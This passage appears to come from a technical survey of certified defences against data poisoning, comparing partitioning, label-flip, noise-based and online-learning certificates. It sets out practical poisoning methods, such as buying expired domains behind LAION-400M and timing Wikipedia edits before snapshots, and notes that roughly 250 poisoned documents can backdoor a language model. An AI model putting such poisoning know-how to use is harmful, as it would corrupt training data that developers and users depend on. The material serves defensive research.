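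Noisy labels make targeted attacks more damaging. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that when no rule fits the clean data perfectly, the unavoidable extra error is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, dη is 1% but √(dη) is 10%. Only a randomised learner can reach this rate. If the labels are almost evenly split, an attacker can push the data across the point where a deterministic learner switches its answer. A randomised learner can instead change its probabilities gradually.

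### Published radii as shares of the training set

The table converts some of Levine and Feizi's results into shares of the training set. The radii are medians, except on the 1s and 7s, where every image has the same radius.

| Dataset | Changes counted | Training examples | Radius | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | insertions and deletions | 60,000 | 509 | 0.85% |
| GTSRB | insertions and deletions | 39,209 | 20 | 0.051% |
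| CIFAR-10 | insertions and deletions | 50,000 | 9 | 0.018% |
| MNIST | label flips | 60,000 | 645 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | label flips | 50,000 | 392 | 0.78% |
| GTSRB | label flips | 39,209 | 176 | 0.45% |
| MNIST 1s and 7s | label flips | 13,007 | 5,952 | 45.8% |

If the attacker alters examples instead of inserting or deleting them, the first three shares halve. Even the MNIST figure for insertions and deletions is below the roughly 1% of malicious mail that ruined the SpamBayes filter. A share can also be a misleading measure of safety, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models regardless of how much training data they had.

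### Why the 1s and 7s withstand so many flips

Levine and Feizi sorted these images into two clusters without using the labels, so the labels are needed only to match each cluster to a digit. Each of the 13,007 base models gets one labelled image. It predicts that image's label for test images in the same cluster and the other digit for the rest.

A radius of 5,952 means that 12,456 labels support one answer and 551 the other. The conjecture's n is close to 1 here, because a single label gives the right answer about 96% of the time. Certified accuracy is 95.5% at every budget up to the radius, because label flips can't change the clusters and the remaining errors come from images in the wrong cluster.

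No defence could do much better, because flipping half the labels would leave the two answers equally well supported. More classes would lower this limit. With ten equally common digits, even if the clusters were perfect, an attacker could make two digits indistinguishable by swapping half of each one's labels, which is 10% of the training set.

As with SS-DPA in general, the images must be trustworthy, because inserted ones could move the clusters.

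### Half the data and beyond

An attacker who controls half of the training set can copy every genuine email and give each copy the opposite label. The training set would look the same if the copies were genuine and the originals fake, so no learner can tell which labels to trust.

Blanc shows how the guarantees weaken before this point. In the malicious noise model, each training example comes from the attacker with probability η. If the learner doesn't randomise, the lowest error it can guarantee for every distribution is about η/(1 − η), the number of poisoned examples per clean one. A randomised learner can halve this. When half the data is poisoned, the limit is 100% error without randomisation and 50% with it, the same as tossing a coin.

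With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the limits are 30% and 15%. The outlier filters described earlier had a certified error of only 7% under that much poison, but that result was for two well-separated digits and assumed that the class centres were known.

A learner can narrow down the possible answers even when most of the data are malicious. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study list-decodable learning, in which the learner returns several answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. Suppose only a quarter of a company's emails are genuine. The attacker can arrange the rest into three groups of the same size, each supporting a different filter. The learner can't tell which group is genuine, but it can return all four filters. It can rule out any smaller group because it knows that the genuine emails make up a quarter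 of the data.

Charikar and colleagues guarantee that an average can be estimated with an error on the order of σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α is the fraction of the data that is genuine, and σ bounds the spread of the genuine data in any direction. Poisoned points can't move the average far unless they are far from the genuine data, in which case they form a separate group.

A few trusted examples can then identify the right answer. Suppose each false filter disagrees with the true one on half of all emails. A false filter has less than a one in 1,000 chance of matching the correct labels on ten trusted emails, and doubling the number of candidate filters requires only about one more trusted email. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model. The trusted emails have to be a random sample of genuine mail, because an attacker who could choose them could control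 which filter is selected.

A longer list can contain a more accurate answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study data whose genuine part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. To include an estimate within ε of the true average, the list needs about

e^(C ln²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates, where C is an unspecified constant. If C were 1 and a quarter of the data were genuine, ε = 0.5 would take about 2,200 candidates and ε = 0.1 about 10^83.

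At ε = 0.5, again ignoring constants, a defender could pick out a good candidate from the list with about 30 trusted points, however many features the data have. Using trusted points alone, a defender with 1,000 features would need about 4,000. But the algorithm isn't yet practical, because the amount of untrusted data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

Trusted data can also help when most of the people labelling a dataset are dishonest. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that PAC guarantees are still possible if the honest labellers make only a limited number of random mistakes. The result covers threshold rules, such as approving every loan application that scores above a cut-off. These rules are much simpler than the ones a spam filter needs.

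## What happens when an attack breaks the certificate's assumptions?

A certificate with a radius of 20 guarantees nothing against 21 changes, or against a kind of change outside the threat model. It can also be false if the trainer's software violates an assumption of the proof.

### Buying part of a dataset for $60

A certificate does not show how much of the data an attacker controls, so the trainer has to estimate separately how much poison someone could realistically get into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this for datasets collected from the web.

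Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes from lists that are years old. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 200,000.

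An attacker may need to poison only a small fraction of the training set. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended 60% of the time.

Partitioning by example can't cover an attack of this size. Replacing 40,800 images counts as 81,600 changes, so DPA would need at least 163,200 partitions. Each base model would then learn from about 2,500 images.

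Attackers can also poison text from Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but many developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a known schedule. An attacker can predict when the snapshot will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just before. Carlini and colleagues estimate that such edits could poison 6.5% of English articles, ignoring bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. They found no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison the two image datasets they checked.

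An attack that exceeds the budget may still fail. Wang and Feizi tested an ensemble of 16 models on ImageNet. An ensemble of this size can never be certified against more than eight changes, or four altered images. They put a black square on some training images and relabelled them as one chosen class. The table shows how often models then assigned that class to test images with the square.

| Altered training images | Single model | Ensemble of 16 |
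|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |

The ensemble still helped with 32 altered images because each base model was trained on only about two of them, and two are often too few to plant a backdoor. But these results are for one simple attack, and a better one might need fewer images.

### Counting sources instead of examples

One person can publish thousands of examples, so it often makes more sense to limit the number of sources an attacker is assumed to control. DPA can certify against this kind of attack if all the data from one source goes in the same partition, as with suppliers of fine-tuning data. If the trainer assigns images to partitions by hashing their domain names, the certified radius is measured in domains.

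If a domain costs $10 a year, the $60 attack involves six domains, and 12 partitions could in principle be enough to certify against it. Each base model would learn from about 34 million images. Even against a $1,000 attack on 100 domains, 200 partitions would leave about two million images for each model.

Partitioning by source works badly if a few sources supply most of the data, because the partitions become very unequal. It also requires sources to be hard to create. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that a single attacker may pose as many users. A certified radius of 20 accounts protects little if an attacker can easily create more. The same limitation applies to user-level differential privacy.

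They propose limiting the attack's timing instead. Suppose a company trains a new spam filter every month on the latest three months of mail, and the latest 24 filters vote on each email. If an attack began within the last two months, only the newest two filters can have trained on poisoned mail. The attack cannot change the verdict if the other 22 favour it by at least two votes, or three if a tie would go the other way.

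A two-month attack affects up to four consecutive filters, because each month's mail is used to train three consecutive filters. Since the attack could have happened at any time, the certificate checks every run of four filters and requires the other 20 to favour the verdict by at least four votes, or five if a tie would go against it. In general, if each model uses n periods of data, an attack lasting τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models. The attacker may send any number of emails during the attack.

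The proof assumes that attackers can't backdate their examples, but the expired-domain attack can break this assumption. If the trainer dates each image by when it entered the list, an image that an attacker replaced last week may appear to be two years old. To prevent this, the trainer would have to use the download date instead. Neither guarantee covers an attack that began early and never stopped.

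Controlling the data better can reduce the poisoning budget a certificate has to cover. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) considers trainers who know that part of their data is clean and applies random subsampling only to the rest.

When a dataset is a list of web addresses, its maintainer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each original image, and the trainer can discard any image that no longer matches. This stops the expired-domain attack if the original images were genuine, but it also discards images that someone has only resized or compressed. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original fingerprints.

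Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold.

If an attack gets through anyway, the trainer may still be able to trace the poisoning back to its source. *UTrace* (2024) is part of a line of research on how to do this.

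### When the attacker makes a different kind of change

Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images it hosts but can't edit the captions in the list. A certificate against label flips therefore gives no protection, even though every label is intact. On CIFAR-10, a trainer who can't trust the images has to use DPA, which certifies a median of nine insertions and deletions, instead of SS-DPA, which certifies a median of 392 label flips.

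A certificate that covers only label flips doesn't apply to an attack that also alters images. For example, a certificate for 392 flips gives no guarantee against ten flips and one altered image, even though this attack makes far fewer changes.

Conversely, certificates for changes to the test input don't cover changes to the training data. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* describes an attack on models that use Cohen and colleagues' noise defence. Poison designed for ordinary training cut an ordinary model's accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but cut the accuracy of a model trained with noise only from 88.8% to 88.4%. The paper's new attack instead aims to shrink the certified radii, and it reduced the average radius for a chosen class by more than 30% using imperceptible changes to the training images. The remaining certificates were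 still true, but only of a model that the attacker had already weakened.

### Leaks before training starts

Developers usually process a dataset in many ways before training on it, and this can break the assumptions behind partitioning. The theorem doesn't apply if a change to one example could affect anything that a base model in another partition uses.

The theorem requires that inserting one training image leave 49 of the 50 base models identical. The image-rescaling constants that Levine and Feizi corrected violated this requirement because they came from the whole training set, so one insertion could change every model's inputs. Among 50,000 images, one insertion can shift the average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most about 0.00002, but the theorem doesn't limit how much a base model might change when its inputs shift slightly.

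The shift can also be large. Suppose a spam filter divides each email's word count by the training-set average. If 10,000 emails contain 200 words on average, adding one email of ten million words raises the average to about 1,200. This cuts the normalized word count of every other email, in every partition, to about a sixth of its previous value.

Removing near-duplicates can also let a single insertion cause many changes to the training set. Suppose 30 genuine emails are all slightly different, but an attacker writes one that resembles each of them closely enough for the software to group all 31 together. If the software keeps only the attacker's email, that insertion has caused 31 changes, counting the 30 deletions and the insertion itself. A certificate with a radius of 9, calculated after deduplication, doesn't cover this attack. The trainer could instead remove duplicates separately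 within each partition.

An attacker can also influence which settings the trainer chooses for a model. Suppose the trainer compares two settings on held-out emails, and the better one classifies just one more email correctly. An attacker who can change two of those emails may get the trainer to choose the other setting, whose predictions the original certificate doesn't cover. The simplest fix is to choose settings on trusted data. Otherwise, the trainer can compute a certificate for each candidate setting and, if all the candidates give the same label, use the smallest radius. Within that radius, the attack can't change the prediction, whichever setting it leads the trainer to choose.

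*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) applies certified defences to classifiers built on an encoder, a network that others have trained to turn inputs into features. The certificates count only changes to the classifier's training set, so they don't cover poison in the pretraining data. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates don't cover it either.

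### When the software doesn't match the theorem

DPA's guarantee also fails if retraining on identical data can produce different votes. In the earlier example, "legitimate" led by 18 votes and the radius was 9. If retraining can change two of the 50 votes by chance, the lead could fall to 14 and the radius to 7. The trainer can rely on this smaller radius only with proof that chance will never change more than two votes.

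A common mistake with random methods is to treat a small sample as exact. If 20 models trained on noisy images all choose the same label, the formula given earlier certifies a radius of only about 0.55σ with 99.9% confidence. A trainer who assumed the label's true share of the vote was 99% would report 2.33σ, more than four times as much.

Levine and Feizi compared partitioning with random selection to see how much partitioning gives up by avoiding this problem. In their example, there are 60,000 labels and each base model sees 50. If 200 labels are flipped, random selection exposes 15.4% of models to at least one flip, and partitioning exposes at most 16.7%. Partitioning is therefore only slightly worse, and sampling error would remove some of random selection's small advantage.

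### Attackers who watch the model learn

Many systems keep learning after release, so an attacker can see how the model responds and adjust the next example. Bose and colleagues calculate a long-run bound that covers an attacker who knows the model's entire history and may send any example within a permitted set.

Suppose a model estimates an average whose true value is 50. Genuine values have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker supplies 1% of the values and can choose anything from 40 to 60. After each value arrives, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it.

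Without an attack, the squared error averages about 0.053 in the long run. An attacker who always sends 60 raises it to about 0.114. The attacker can raise the error more by pushing the estimate further in whichever direction it has already drifted, sending 60 when it is above 50 and 40 when it is below.

The certificate covers these strategies and all others. Write θ for the current estimate and θ′ for the next one. If the function λ from the earlier description of this method is λ(θ) = 6.03(θ − 50)², the quantity

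(θ − 50)² + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

never exceeds about 0.140, whatever the estimate is and whatever the attacker sends. No attacker can therefore push the long-run squared error above 0.140.

Bose and colleagues also tested linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. They chose the learner's settings on different pairs, such as 4s and 9s when the test was on 1s and 7s, so the choice didn't depend on the data under attack. Three simulated attacks always did less damage than the certificate allowed. The researchers ran a similar test on a model that scores how helpful a chatbot's replies are.

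This guarantee assumes that each example has the same fixed chance of being poisoned, so it doesn't cover an attacker who saves up examples and sends 1,000 in a row. The bound also applies only to the long-run average, so the model could perform badly for a day, or every time on one person's email. In the tests, Bose and colleagues reduced each input to 30 features, chosen to capture the most variation in the dataset. The certificate treats those features as fixed and wouldn't cover an attacker whose examples influenced the choice.

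Certificates for a fixed dataset can cover some adaptive attacks. DPA's theorem depends only on how far the final dataset is from the clean one, so it holds however the attacker chose the poison. AGT's threat model allows the attacker to pick new examples for every batch, so its intervals also contain the results of attacks that react to each training step.

An attack may change what honest users contribute. Suppose ten malicious emails make a filter block a supplier, which keeps 200 of the supplier's emails out of the training set. The observed set then differs from the clean set by 210 changes, so a certificate with a radius of 20 would not cover this attack, even though the attacker sent only ten emails.

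### The assumptions side by side

The table compares the main families of certificates. The last column gives the size of the largest tests, which can be large even when the radius is small.

| Family | What is bounded | What the trainer must trust | Deterministic? | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning (DPA) | insertions and deletions | repeatable training, and anything the base models share | yes | 1.28 million ImageNet images |
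| Partitioned labels (SS-DPA) | label flips | all inputs | yes | 60,000 MNIST images |
| Bagging | altered, inserted or deleted examples | random draws the attacker can't predict | no | 60,000 MNIST images |
| Noise on labels | label flips | all inputs and features | yes, for linear classifiers | 60,000 MNIST images |
| Noise on images | combined size of all changes | labels, and any denoising model | no | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images |
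| Differential privacy | changed records or users | secrecy of the noise | no | about 450,000 records, with decision trees |
| Parameter intervals (AGT) | number of altered examples, and sometimes the size of each change | starting values and training order | yes | about two million electricity readings |
| Kernel methods | label flips, or small changes to inputs | links between items, and all inputs if only labels can change | yes, for infinitely wide networks | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images |
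| Outlier filtering | share of added examples | a clean set for calculating the bound | no | 13,007 images of 1s and 7s |
| Joint backdoor certificates (PECAN) | insertions, deletions and trigger size | same as for DPA | yes | 600,000 programs |
| Language-model ensembles (Ghitu and Wicker) | insertions and deletions after pretraining | the pretrained model | yes, with fixed random choices | 50,000 examples and 500 models |
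| Voting over time periods | when an attack began or how long it lasted | timestamps | yes | 191,939 news headlines |
| Online learning (Bose and colleagues) | chance that each new example is malicious | the clean distribution and the features | no, long-run average only | linear classifiers with 30 features |
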